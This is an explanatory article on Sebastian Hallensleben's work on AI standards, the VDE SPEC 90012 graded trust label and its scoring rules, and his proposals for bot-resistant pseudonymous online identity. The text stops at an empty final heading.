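# Sebastian Hallensleben: work and public positions on trustworthy AI at VDE, in European standards and at the OECD

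## Career, posts and the standards system he works in

Sebastian Hallensleben, a German trained as a physicist, works on standards, testing and labels for artificial intelligence (AI). At VDE, the German Association for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies, he led work on a voluntary label that grades AI products from A to G. He also became chair of JTC 21, the joint committee in which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards for the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act as the first legal framework on AI. In both roles he has worked on how to show that an AI system deserves trust, though only the standards carry legal weight.

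### From physics to VDE

Hallensleben came to physics through an interest in astronomy and turned to digital subjects after his PhD, according to Table.Media's *Sebastian Hallensleben* (2021). RegHorizon's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, an undated speaker biography, lists the jobs that followed. He started in IT development and solutions architecture (the design of whole computer systems) in the financial and telecoms sectors. He later developed international infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water, and ran dialogues between researchers, industry and policymakers. Some of these dialogues were on federal research foresight, the attempt to identify important research topics early.

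He was at VDE by June 2018, when he was listed with a VDE address as the contact for its *Weite Verbreitung von KI als Standardwerkzeug* ("Widespread use of AI as a standard tool"), a scenario of where AI would stand in Germany in 2025. About 70 experts and users developed the scenario, so it is not a statement of his own views, but it describes much of the work he went on to do. In it, Germany and the EU agree on a code for AI in sensitive uses, for example through a standardisation process. AI products gradually become testable and certifiable, and a seal for "EU-compliant AI" begins to set European products apart from Chinese and American ones. Developers benefit from the rules because they no longer have to make controversial decisions alone and face less mistrust and less risk of liability.

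VDE is a non-profit association more than 130 years old. It had 24,997 members in June 2024, of whom 23,487 were individuals and the rest companies and other organisations, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Its division DKE represents German interests in European and international electrotechnical standardisation. VDE also publishes its own technical rules, and it tests and certifies products. VDE (2026) calls itself the only organisation in the world to combine science, standardisation, testing, certification and consulting, with more than 2,000 employees at over 60 locations. In the register it presents itself as a neutral adviser and objects to the word "lobby", though it reported spending between €610,001 and €620,000 on representing its interests in 2025. Commercial activity was its largest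 source of income that year, and membership fees ranked last of the five sources it listed.

Hallensleben headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, where he was responsible for developing new products and services. He also advised the German parliament, several federal ministries and the European Commission, and drew up frameworks for them. He led the AI Ethics Impact Group, which aimed to turn ethical principles for AI into something engineers could apply. His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, also connects him with the launch of the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the AI Quality Summit, an international conference. The profile lists both under "characterising AI quality", meaning ways to describe and measure how good an AI system is. He has called AI quality and AI ethics "hard to define, and even harder to achieve" in an older AI Commons biography, also titled *Sebastian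 Hallensleben*.

### The move to Resaro

He left VDE between 2024 and early 2025. WAICF's *Sebastian HALLENSLEBEN*, a biography for a 2024 AI festival in Cannes, still lists him as VDE's head of digitalisation and AI. His journal article *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), accepted in December 2024, gives his affiliation as JTC 21 and "Independent Scholar", and its author's note describes his work at VDE as past. Resaro (2025) then announced him as its chief trust officer, calling him the "former Head of AI and Digital Trust at VDE". He used the new title on his slides for a workshop on 8 May 2025, *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025).

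Resaro has headquarters in Singapore and, since 2025, in Munich. It sells testing and evaluation of AI systems as a service and as software tools; Sifted's *Quality is key* calls it an "AI test lab". It tells customers that general benchmarks reveal too little and that they need tests and measures designed for their particular use. Later in 2025, when Resaro appointed a new chief technology officer, it described its mission as building a foundational platform for AI testing and assurance (giving buyers and regulators grounds for confidence in a system). Hallensleben's role there includes working towards standards for measuring the quality of AI in specific uses, according to ETSI's *Sebastian Hallensleben*. He also started the Digital Trust Convention, chairs its programme, and advises KI Park, a Berlin organisation co-founded by Resaro's German chief executive, Olly Salzmann.

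Many event pages do not fully reflect his move from VDE to Resaro. Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, for a forum in Brussels in September 2026, names Resaro in the heading but describes the VDE job in the present tense in the text below. The OECD profile mixes up the two jobs and calls him chief trust officer at VDE, a post he never held. StandICT.eu's *Sebastian Hallensbelen*, which misspells his name, is undated and lists only VDE. His slides of May 2025 and Resaro's own announcement are more reliable where such pages disagree about his employer.

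### Committee posts

His chairmanship of JTC 21 is the easiest of his posts to trace over time. The OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, an event biography from 2023, lists him as chair. CEN-CENELEC (2025) gave him the same title when he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Bitkom's *AI Act Standardisation* (2025), the programme entry for his talk on 17 September 2025, also lists him as chair. He returned to the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) named him as chair in its report of 6 August. He probably still held the post in December 2026, but the August report is the latest firm evidence.

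He belongs to ONE.AI, the network of AI experts at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues guidance on AI. His OECD profile places him in the expert groups on AI incidents and AI futures, and lists a February 2021 session on a draft framework for classifying AI systems. In 2023 he co-chaired the network's group on classification and risk assessment, a role he still listed in May 2025. Another OECD biography from 2023 lists his field as "AI risk and accountability".

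StandICT, an EU programme on standards for information technology, made him chair of its working group on trusted information, which studied online bots and fakes in 2021 and published its report in early 2022. He also sat on the programme's expert advisory board. Biographies from 2023 mention roles in AI committees at the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the global standards body for electrical technology. The 2024 festival biography lists the Council of Europe again and adds the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. None of these biographies names the committees or describes his work on them. Bitkom's *Dr Sebastian Hallensleben*, the biography for the September 2025 event, omits all four organisations, so the roles may have ended by then.

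### How people make a standard

A technical standard is a voluntary document in which interested parties agree on how to build, test or describe something. Hallensleben describes the core of standards work as building consensus and stating the result concretely enough to guide engineers in their daily work.

Most standards start with companies. When enough organisations see value in a new standard, their experts propose it through their national standards committee. Experts then draft a text and revise it until most of those involved can agree. No rule defines "most", but Hallensleben says people generally take it to mean close to unanimity. Committees work on AI standards at three levels: SC 42, a global committee of ISO and IEC; JTC 21 in Europe; and national committees, which follow and vote on drafts from the other two. An international standard does not automatically override a European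 one.

Only national members can vote in a European technical committee. Each may send up to three delegates, while the European Commission, ISO, IEC and outside organisations formally linked to the committee attend as non-voting observers, according to training slides for newly appointed committee officers (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The committee appoints its chair. As chair, Hallensleben has considerable influence over how the work proceeds, but he cannot decide alone what goes into a standard.

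He acknowledges that the process is not democratic. Laws get their legitimacy from parliaments and elected governments, while standards, he writes, get theirs from near-unanimous agreement and the duty to include every group the standard would affect. The chair and the secretary in particular have to seek out missing groups and try to involve them. In practice, unequal funding makes this harder. Large companies can pay people to work on standards full-time, while experts from universities and civil society fit it in beside other duties and may struggle to cover their travel. The full-time experts also know the procedures better, which, he writes, makes it easier for them "to advance the agenda of their employer".

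That observation is relevant to his own position too, because VDE and Resaro both sell testing and could gain business from standards that call for more of it. In his Shanghai keynote of July 2026, he described the next phase of AI standardisation as a move towards measurable quality and testing methods, which is close to what Resaro offers. This doesn't show that he has used his position as chair to benefit his employer, and a committee on AI testing would have trouble finding experts without such ties. But the rule that many parties must agree matters more when committee members, including the chair, have something to gain.

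A VDE SPEC is a specification that a consortium writes under VDE's auspices. The consortium does not have to involve every affected group, so a few organisations that want the same thing can finish one quickly, without waiting for near-unanimity across a whole field or dozens of countries. Hallensleben's AI label is one such specification, VDE SPEC 90012. However, a VDE SPEC has a weaker claim to represent anyone outside the consortium, and it has no special standing under EU product law.

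### How a standard gains legal effect

A standard gains that standing through the New Legislative Framework, the EU system in which public authorities make laws that set mandatory goals for products, and private, independent organisations write voluntary standards that give the technical detail on how to meet them. The EU has used it since 2008, and its forerunners go back to the 1980s. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026) lists toys, machinery, medical devices, railways and AI among the fields where the framework applies. Hallensleben argues for this arrangement on the grounds that lawmakers often lack specialist knowledge and need years to negotiate a complex law, whereas standards bodies have the specialists and can in many cases work somewhat faster.

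The European Commission initiates harmonised standards, which are meant to support EU law, by sending the European standards organisations a request with a list of items and a deadline. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC. Hallensleben notes that this creates some friction among experts who are used to choosing their own topics and working at their own pace. If the Commission judges the finished standard substantial and strict enough to underpin the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, where EU laws are also published.

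Even then, companies do not have to follow the standard. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its product meets the part of the law that the standard covers. Hallensleben calls harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance" because they remove legal uncertainty.

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and requires it to be appropriately accurate, but sets no test or pass mark. A company selling such software could devise its own tests, but it wouldn't know in advance whether an authority would accept them. If a harmonised standard for accuracy exists, the company can apply that instead and rely on the presumption of conformity. An authority may still challenge the product, but it then has to show what is wrong with it. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if the standard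 leaves out the quality of training data, the company must show in some other way that its data meet the Act's requirements. If the company had followed a VDE SPEC on accuracy instead, it could use that as evidence of careful work, but it would still have to convince the authority that the work satisfied the law.

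## A graded label for AI products, 2019 to 2022, and its later use

The label began in 2019, when VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, brought philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists together as the AI Ethics Impact Group. Hallensleben led the project, which produced *From Principles to Practice* (2020). By then, governments, companies and researchers had published well over a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Nearly all mentioned values such as privacy, fairness and transparency. But developers could not learn from them how to build a transparent system, and regulators could not check whether developers had done so.

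The group proposed the VCIO model for grading an AI system, a label for displaying the grades, and a risk matrix for deciding how good the grades must be for a given use.

### How the 2020 proposal works

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The group explained part of the idea with the example of a lake, where the value is water quality. One possible criterion is whether people can drink the water, and the phosphate level is an indicator of that. The observable would be the measured amount of phosphate. People who fish in the lake may prefer another criterion, whether the water feeds the fish. A low phosphate level suits fish less well than it suits drinkers, so the same lake can do well or badly depending on the criterion. For this reason the group held that nobody can derive criteria from values, or indicators from criteria, by logic alone, and that people have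 to argue about the choice at every level.

The label shows a separate grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The group chose them after comparing earlier sets of principles. In *Operationalising Trust*, a talk at a summer school in Stuttgart, Hallensleben (2023) showed a table in which privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of 21 documents, and certification of AI products in only four.

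A system keeps the same grades wherever people use it. Software that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend gets the same label whether a court uses it to decide on parole or a social service uses it to plan support after release. The risk matrix distinguishes between such uses by how much harm the system could do and how dependent people are on its decision. People are more dependent when they cannot switch to another system or challenge the result. A recommendation algorithm poses little risk when it picks clothing advertisements and a great deal when it controls access to medicines. The matrix has five classes. Uses in class 0 need no rating, and regulators should permit no AI in class 4, for which the example is autonomous weapons. For classes 1 to 3, a regulator could demand minimum grades, such as a B or better for every value in class 2.

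The label's central method, the VCIO model, builds on earlier work by Christoph Hubig, a philosopher at TU Darmstadt, and the risk matrix came from Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig at TU Kaiserslautern. The worked examples drew on Algo.Rules, a set of design principles by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank iRights.Lab. Hallensleben's own part was to lead the group and connect its label with the standards committees he was already running. The European Parliament and the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI both looked into the proposal, according to the University of Stuttgart, whose computing centre took part in the project.

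### Hallensleben's case for describing systems

In his talks, Hallensleben favoured a label that gives a standardised description of the AI system itself, such as "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B". He contrasted the label with two other ways of handling AI ethics through standards. One is to write explicit ethical rules, for example that a car should spare a child before an old person. The other is to prescribe only processes, such as an ethics board in every company.

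People can agree on a description even if they disagree about what is acceptable. Hallensleben called the acceptable level a political decision that each jurisdiction makes differently. Under fixed rules, a standards committee would have to make that decision for everyone, while process rules leave it to the company. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that process rules invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. But the group conceded that they work better where people disagree about a value or where its meaning depends on the situation, so its indicators cover both the system and the way people build and run it.

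He also argued that a label would let a company stand out with a responsible product and would make competition fairer. In the VDE magazine article *Trust in AI*, Strehlitz (2022) reported how Hallensleben expected people to use it. A bank choosing software for credit applications could look at the transparency grade and reconsider its choice. A developer could see what it would take to raise a system's fairness from E to A. Lawmakers could set minimum grades for particular uses.

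Hallensleben named the energy label for household appliances as his model. The format carries over, but a laboratory can measure an appliance's electricity use, while transparency can't be measured until someone decides what counts as transparent. He also acknowledged the label's limits. Disclosing the training data does not explain why a neural network turned down a particular loan applicant, and he told Strehlitz that "we have no idea" whether such an explanation is possible.

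### From questions to grades: VDE SPEC 90012

VDE published the label's technical basis on 25 April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated it, and Hallensleben led the project. His VDE colleagues Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the text, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Ten of the 17 other experts in the project group worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing company TÜV Süd, and the rest came from universities, research institutes and iRights.Lab. The group included no consumer organisation, although the label was partly for consumers, and VDE published no draft for comment. A VDE SPEC doesn't require consumer representation or a public draft.

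The specification has five values instead of six. Justice became fairness, and environmental sustainability became a criterion under fairness. The five values cover 15 criteria and 53 indicators, and each indicator is a question with a set of graded answers.

| Value | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets; documentation of the system's operation; intelligibility; accessibility | 12 |
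| Accountability | Processes over the life cycle; liability; human oversight | 11 |
| Privacy | Data processing; protection of personal data; consent and information | 8 |
| Fairness | Fairness during development; working and supply-chain conditions; ecological sustainability | 12 |
| Reliability | Reliability by design; reliability in operation | 10 |

The first indicator under transparency, T1.1, covers whether the developer has documented where the data came from. The assessor picks the answer that fits the product.

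| Grade | Documentation of the data's origin (T1.1) |
|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of how people handled the data, who collected them and by what method |
| B | The same kind of datasheets, but with some details missing |
| C | Some information on these points, with gaps and without structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information on the data's origin |
| E, F | No answer defined |
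| G | No documentation |

To combine the answers, the assessor turns each grade into a penalty score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, with one point per grade. For example, the criterion "documentation of data sets" has two indicators, T1.1 and a question about the characteristics of the data. If a product gets an A for one and a B for the other, the average is 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to get the grade for the value. The assessor leaves out any indicator that does not apply to the product. If a product uses several data sets of different quality, the worst one determines the answer.

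Two kinds of indicator, called anchors, can override the average within a criterion. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. For example, a developer who can justify the claim that a data set contains no personal data gets an A for the protection of personal data, whatever the other answers are.

That is the only anchor marked in the specification's indicator tables. They contain no negative anchor, although Hallensleben had presented T1.1 as one in an undated set of slides, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, and did so again in July 2023. If T1.1 were a negative anchor, a developer with no record of where the data came from but a thorough analysis of their characteristics would get a G for the documentation criterion. Under the published table, the same developer gets the average of 6 and 0, which is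 3, or a D.

The specification sets no minimum grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt left that choice to companies, users and public authorities, in keeping with Hallensleben's view that a standard should describe a product and that what is good enough should be a political decision.

### What the grades can hide

Anchors work only within a criterion, so nothing can override the average when the assessor combines criteria into a value. Suppose a product gets an A for three of the four transparency criteria and a G for the documentation of its data sets. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the label shows a C for transparency. A product with a C for all four criteria gets the same grade, so a buyer who needs to know where the data came from cannot use the label to tell the two apart.

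The rules also allow more extreme results. A company that does not comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gets a G for data processing. If it gets an A for the other two privacy criteria, its average is 2 and the label shows a C for privacy. Similarly, a developer who never looked for bias and never defined fairness could still get a C for fairness by using renewable energy, recycling its electronic waste and checking working conditions among its suppliers.

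The AI Ethics Impact Group had anticipated the problem in 2020, when it compared averaging with school marks, where a good test makes up for a bad one, and recommended minimum requirements instead, as in ratings of water quality. It reasoned that all indicators are equally important and necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. Checking for bias, for instance, achieves nothing if nobody then acts on the results. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also treated the criteria as equally significant, but averaged them for that reason. If the transparency grade could be no higher than the lowest grade on any of its criteria, the product with the undocumented data would get a G for transparency.

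Averaging rewards every improvement, whereas minimum requirements, as the group itself noted, give a company little reason to improve anything except its weakest point. The group suggested adding a plus sign to reward products that exceed the minimum. But averaging helps developers more than buyers, and buyers are the people who read labels. Printing the 15 criterion grades next to the five value grades would solve most of the problem.

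Buyers also need to know who did the grading. In 2020 the group first thought that manufacturers could declare the poor grades, E to G, themselves, while grades A to D would need an independent assessment. The scheme that Hallensleben presented in 2023 let companies choose between an external audit and a declaration based on their own evaluation, whatever the grade. Self-declaration is cheaper and had political support. Fourteen EU member states had called for more self-certification of AI, according to the *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023) by the EU-funded project Adra-e. But experience with other labels is discouraging. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (2023), a German paper on AI certification, cited a study of large shopping sites in Germany, which found that only 14% of the products labelled as sustainable carried a credible seal checked by a third party. The AI label's criteria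 are much more detailed than a vague claim of sustainability, but a company that grades itself still has an interest in interpreting them generously.

Another objection is that the label reduces ethics to a checklist. Many of the 53 questions are about whether a company has documented something or set up a process, not how well the system treats people. To get an A for measuring fairness, a company needs several suitable metrics, developed with the people affected and open to the public, but it does not need good results on them. A hiring tool could therefore get the top grade on this indicator while its published metrics showed that it rejected far more qualified women than men.

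The 2020 examples had gone further, because the best answer on bias in training data required the developer to have ensured certain kinds of equal treatment between groups. This requirement would have been hard to turn into a general rule, since common statistical definitions of fairness conflict when the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Hallensleben could also reply that requiring a result is a political decision of the kind a standard should avoid, but a label can report a result without requiring one, as the energy label does with electricity use.

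Another difficulty for the label is the group's own statement that every level of the VCIO model needs fresh decisions about values. Hauschke and Hildebrandt quoted this statement in the specification, but then fixed one set of questions and equal weights for all kinds of product. They had little choice, since buyers can compare two products only if both are assessed on the same questions. A grade is therefore partly a judgement by the consortium. For instance, the consortium decided that ecological sustainability should count for a third of the fairness grade, and a different group might well have decided otherwise.

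### What became of the label

On 10 October 2022, six months after publication, VDE agreed in Paris to work with Confiance.ai, a publicly funded French programme whose members included Airbus, Renault and Thales. In *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), VDE promised a joint label by 2023, with a later extension to the rest of Europe. Hallensleben said he was convinced that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, in Europe and worldwide.

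In July 2023 he still described the work with France as "ongoing". The AI Trust Alliance, which was to license the label and keep a public database of labelled products, was "under construction". There is no sign that the joint label ever appeared.

No product with the German label has come to light either. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the method. VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* still offers the specification for free but names no labelled product. Companies may have used the questions in development or purchasing without publishing any grades. But AI products have sold worldwide without the label, so Hallensleben's 2022 prediction was wrong.

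One likely reason is that the label never gained the legal backing its designers wanted. In 2020 the group asked the European Commission to prepare legislation that would give the framework a status similar to the energy label's. The EU chose to support the AI Act with harmonised standards instead. Hallensleben said in his slides that for many products, an audit against the specification would also bring conformity under the Act. But a VDE SPEC gives no presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards and for common specifications that the Commission adopts. A company subject to the Act would therefore have had to pay for the label on top of its compliance work.

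VDE has since worked on a different voluntary scheme. VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced a German project to develop a test seal that would accompany regulation. VDE (2025) then presented the result, a quality standard for low-risk AI systems with an online testing portal. Its partners included PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. Low-risk systems are a more promising market for a voluntary scheme because the AI Act places few requirements on them, so companies that want to prove their quality need another way to do it. By February 2026, VDE was offering to help companies evaluate such systems (VDE, *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

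The new standard has much the same aim as the label, but VDE lists it as a separate scheme alongside VDE SPEC 90012. VDE's announcements do not establish that the standard uses the VCIO model. Hallensleben was still at VDE when the project began but had left by the time the standard was published.

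## Proposals for trust and identity online, from 2021

While VDE's consortium was writing the specification for the AI label, Hallensleben also took up the question of how people online can tell whether they are dealing with a person. On 31 August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Table.Media published its profile *Sebastian Hallensleben* under a quotation from him, "We need an identity infrastructure". EUREL's *Trust and Identity* (2021) lists him and Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, on the programme of an online event on the subject that October.

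He developed the argument as chair of StandICT's working group on trusted information. According to StandICT.eu, the group was set up to summarise the threat from automated fakes and bots, list possible countermeasures and identify missing standards. The group's eight other members included the philosopher Andreas Kaminski and the British peer Tim Clement-Jones. Hallensleben edited their report, *Trust in the European digital space in the age of automated bots and fakes*, which came out in January 2022.

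### Fabricated people

Influence campaigns with fake accounts already existed in 2022, but the group worried that they were about to become cheap. Since 2018 almost anyone had been able to fake video and audio recordings, and software could produce any number of photographs of people who do not exist. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could turn a list of product features into one review or many slightly different ones. The group saw a tipping point in a demonstration that combined such tools to create, from a short prompt, a LinkedIn-style profile of an invented person who could also chat.

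In politics, someone with thousands of such profiles can simulate a majority or drown out real participants. In business, fake reviews hurt shops and the sharing economy, where strangers rely on each other's ratings. The group mentioned the legal system only in general terms, but in a Brussels talk, *Trust in the Digital Space & Artificial Intelligence*, Hallensleben (2023) warned that courts face both fabricated evidence and real evidence that people reject. A genuine recording is much less persuasive once anyone can plausibly call it a fake. The group similarly argued that disinformation in the news has already worked when people "no longer know what else to believe", even if they never accept the lie.

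The group admitted that these harms were not yet widespread, but it wanted to act because the tools and the motives existed and a standard typically takes three to four years to write. Some experts doubted that bots were much of a problem. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a statement for a German parliamentary inquiry, Gallwitz (2020) argued that the studies behind the widespread belief in social bots had serious methodological flaws. He wrote before GPT-3, so his criticism concerns how common bots were then, not what later software could do. It is still a good reason to ask for evidence of actual harm as well as demonstrations.

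### Why detection is not enough

Most measures against fakes try to detect them. The group called this an arms race that the detectors cannot win, because the same AI methods that find telltale traces can also be used to remove them. Fact-checking takes too much labour to keep up with automated production. Teaching people to check their sources shifts the work to individuals who lack the time and may not want to. The group still valued detection, but only in a supporting role.

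By 2025 Hallensleben had put the point more strongly. In his article on generative AI and standards, he expected bad actors to produce a flood of content "that cannot be reliably detected". He cited no error rates for detection tools in either text, and the working group had left a comparison of the tools out of its scope, so his case rests on a general argument about how the technology develops. Pam Dixon, who directs the World Privacy Forum, was more hopeful. In *Remarks of Pam Dixon at the First Digital Trust Convention*, from November 2024, she pointed to rapid progress in finding groups of accounts that act in coordination. This analysis doesn't need to establish whether a machine wrote a particular post. The working group had counted activity patterns as part of the same arms race. An operator can vary the timing and wording of posts, but doing so for thousands of accounts is harder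 than polishing one fake.

The group's alternative came from philosophy. People learn most of what they know from others, so they have to decide whom to believe. One way is to collect evidence about the speaker, such as how often he has been right. But they must then know which of his statements were true, which on most subjects means asking someone else, whom they must also assess. Detection software has the same weakness, since its users must trust it. Another way is to trust a speaker because he vouches for what he says and takes responsibility for it. This explains why people feel betrayed by a lie and not merely surprised, but it doesn't help them tell who deserves trust. The group favoured an approach developed by Kaminski, which treats trustworthiness as a virtue that people show in how they act and that both sides must value.

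All of these approaches require people to know whom they are dealing with, at least well enough to recognise the same person again. From this the group concluded that there can be no trust without identity. Identity is necessary for trust but far from sufficient. Hallensleben's slides from 2023 list honesty and good judgement alongside confirmed identity, and an identity system can directly supply only confirmed identity.

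### How a bot-resistant pseudonymous identity works

Verified real names would keep most bots out, but the group rejected a general requirement to use them because it would remove protection from whistleblowers, people under authoritarian governments and anyone who wants to keep work and private opinions apart. Anonymous users have that protection, but nobody can tell them from bots. The group therefore proposed "authentic pseudonyms", or bot-resistant pseudonymous identities. Nobody can trace such a pseudonym to the real person behind it, and each person can have only one per platform.

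The group's most concrete example was a function that German ID cards have had since 2011. Suppose Anna has such a card and wants to review a robot lawnmower.

1. The German state checks who Anna is and issues her card. The chip holds a secret number, *s*.
2. Anna goes to a review site, which sends its own identifier, *p*, to the card.
3. The card calculates a token, *f(s, p)*. The function *f* works in only one direction, so the site cannot get from the token back to Anna.
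4. The site confirms that a genuine card produced the token and checks whether the token already belongs to an account. If it does not, Anna chooses a username and posts her review.
5. If she tries to open a second account, the card produces the same token and the site turns her down. On a travel site *p* is different, so the token is too, and the two sites cannot work out that both accounts are hers.

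The review site receives the token, the username and the review, but not Anna's name, address or date of birth. Readers can see that a real person holds the account. The state takes no part in the exchange and does not learn which sites she uses. But if she bought the lawnmower from the same site, it already has her name and address from the order, and the pseudonym hides her identity only from other customers.

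The system also lets a platform block someone who calls for violence and keep that person from returning under a new name. In the German version, though, the token depends on the card as well as the person, so a banned user can return with a new card, and an honest reviewer who loses her card also loses her reputation.

The procedure does not show that Anna owns the lawnmower or wrote the review herself. She could paste in text from a chatbot or let an AI agent run the account. Its benefit is that someone with one card gets one account instead of ten thousand. The group acknowledged that criminals could steal credentials, but did not expect them to steal enough for mass-produced bots. Renting is a more serious problem, because people might rent out their identities for a few euros, and a few hundred accounts are enough to change a lawnmower's rating.

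The group compared three ways to build such a system.

| Basis of the pseudonym | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| National ID card | Mature cryptography and an existing standard; users need to trust only the card issuer | Only Germany had the function in 2022; many Europeans were reluctant to use ID cards online |
| Digital wallet, usually a phone app in which people keep their own credentials | Fits the EU's plans for digital identity; could work worldwide | Competing designs and immature standards; some versions need a trusted third party |
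| Account with a company such as Apple or Google, plus a trustee who derives the pseudonym from it | Very large number of existing users; probably convenient | Conflicts with European data protection policy and with advertising-based business models |

The 2022 report sets out requirements and some candidate technologies, but it does not choose between the technologies or specify a protocol. It also leaves open how people would recover a compromised identity, how to protect the system against quantum computers, how long an identity should exist before others rely on it, and whether organisations and devices should have one too. Engineers building a system from the report would have to make most of the difficult decisions themselves.

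### Missing standards and 20 recommendations

The group found plenty of standards work on digital identity, at ISO, the web consortium W3C and half a dozen other bodies, but very few European projects on fakes and disinformation, and none on their automated production. It asked for standards for connecting information to its source and for bot-resistant pseudonymous identities, and for standards or protocols for assigning and tracking trust.

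The group made 20 recommendations. Four were general, mostly that Europe should accept the paper's diagnosis of the problem. Six were for the standards bodies. For example, the group wanted CEN and CENELEC to set up a focus group on pseudonymous identities, and wanted new standards to fit the EU's existing rules on electronic identification. Seven were for policymakers. The group asked them to treat pseudonymous identity as a public responsibility, like passports, to fund it permanently, and to test the principle of "One Person, One Voice" in petitions and public consultations. The last three were for everyone involved, and included school curricula and coalitions with bodies such as the G7 and the OECD.

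Prabhat Agarwal, who then headed the European Commission's unit for digital services and platforms, wrote a friendly foreword to the report. This shows that the proposal reached the relevant unit, but not that the Commission adopted any of it. The report carries the usual notice that its views are not the Commission's.

### The campaign for the idea

VDE had already held a conference on AI-driven bots and fakes with the German ministries for economic affairs and justice, according to interface's *Fachkonferenz „Vertrauen im Zeitalter KI-gestützter Bots und Fakes“* (2021). On 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT was released, participants at a G7 conference on online safety discussed privacy-protecting identities as a stronger measure than fact-checking or media education. The Partnership on AI's *G7 Multi-Stakeholder Conference on eSafety* (2022) lists Kaminski and a representative of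 the travel review site HolidayCheck among the panellists, but not Hallensleben, whose group had made the same argument.

The OECD devoted a session of its ministerial meeting to the topic in December 2022. According to the OECD's *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI* (2025), the session led to a coalition for a "Global Challenge" to build trust. VDE was among the founders. ChatGPT made the subject easier to explain. In 2023 Hallensleben joined a panel that KI Park's *TECH TALK* (2023) advertised as mapping a path to "a new architecture of trust and identity". The Partnership on AI lists the panel's speakers.

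KI Park, which he advises, also ran the Digital Trust Challenge, a competition for ideas against fake news, bots and trolls. Teams from 13 countries entered, and five presented at the final on 11 May 2023, as KI Park (2023) reported. VDE had a seat on the jury, according to KI Park's *Challenge*. Factiverse, a Norwegian company that sells automated fact-checking, won. It was therefore taking part in the arms race that Hallensleben's group considered unwinnable. A start-up could demonstrate fact-checking software in 2023, whereas an identity system needs issuers, platforms and users all at once.

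His influence is clearest at the Digital Trust Convention, an international conference first held at the OECD in Paris on 15 November 2024. The World Privacy Forum described him as its core organiser. The second convention was at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on 6 and 7 November 2025. By then the agenda had widened. Mila's *Digital Trust Convention 2025* (2025) included the question of which business models would reward constructive debate, as well as how to recognise real people without invading their privacy. The second convention led to a shared statement, the Montreal Memorandum.

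The organisers scheduled the third convention for 4 December 2026, again in Paris. *The Digital Trust Convention* (OECD, 2026) describes a planned shift "towards action and operationalisation", with sessions on privacy-protecting identities and on credentials for AI agents. Almost five years after the StandICT report, the organisers were still looking for ways to put its central proposal into practice.

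### Objections

Although Dixon's organisation co-hosted the convention, she warned in her speech there against tying legal identity to content. She argued that such systems invite misuse and that many countries restrict the purposes for which anyone may reuse a mandatory legal identity. She was objecting to embedding identity data in files, and explicitly excluded the identification of account holders. Her warning therefore applies more to the group's call for standards that trace information to its originator than to pseudonymous accounts. The group proposed to protect privacy with cryptography that prevents anyone from linking pseudonyms, but cryptography does not hide a person's writing style or the details in their posts. And if platforms come to give unverified accounts little reach, people who stay fully anonymous will still be able to post, but few others will see what they write.

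People without official papers could lose more. The group asked how to include the many people whose lives are barely documented, but had no solution beyond the hope that wallets could work in countries without trustworthy institutions. Dixon also warned against dividing the world into "standard makers" and "standard takers". One alternative that requires no papers is for people to gather in many places at the same time, with everyone present receiving one anonymous token. This is fairer to people without papers, but far less convenient than a card.

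Issuers would gain considerable power. A government could deny credentials to its opponents, or issue thousands to invented citizens for use in its own campaigns. This matters a great deal because the group itself counted Russian influence operations as part of the threat. Platforms would have to decide which countries' credentials to accept, and excluding a country would also shut out its honest users. The group wanted to limit the need for trusted third parties, but it did not address dishonest states. Lasting bans are also a concern, because a user blocked by mistake could no longer start again. The system would need a reliable appeals process, which the group did not describe.

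Real people also spread falsehoods, a problem the group listed as an open question and did not answer. Pseudonymous identities would at least limit each of them to one account per platform and give readers a track record to judge. They would do little to stop a popular figure from misleading millions of followers from a single account.

### What exists in late 2026

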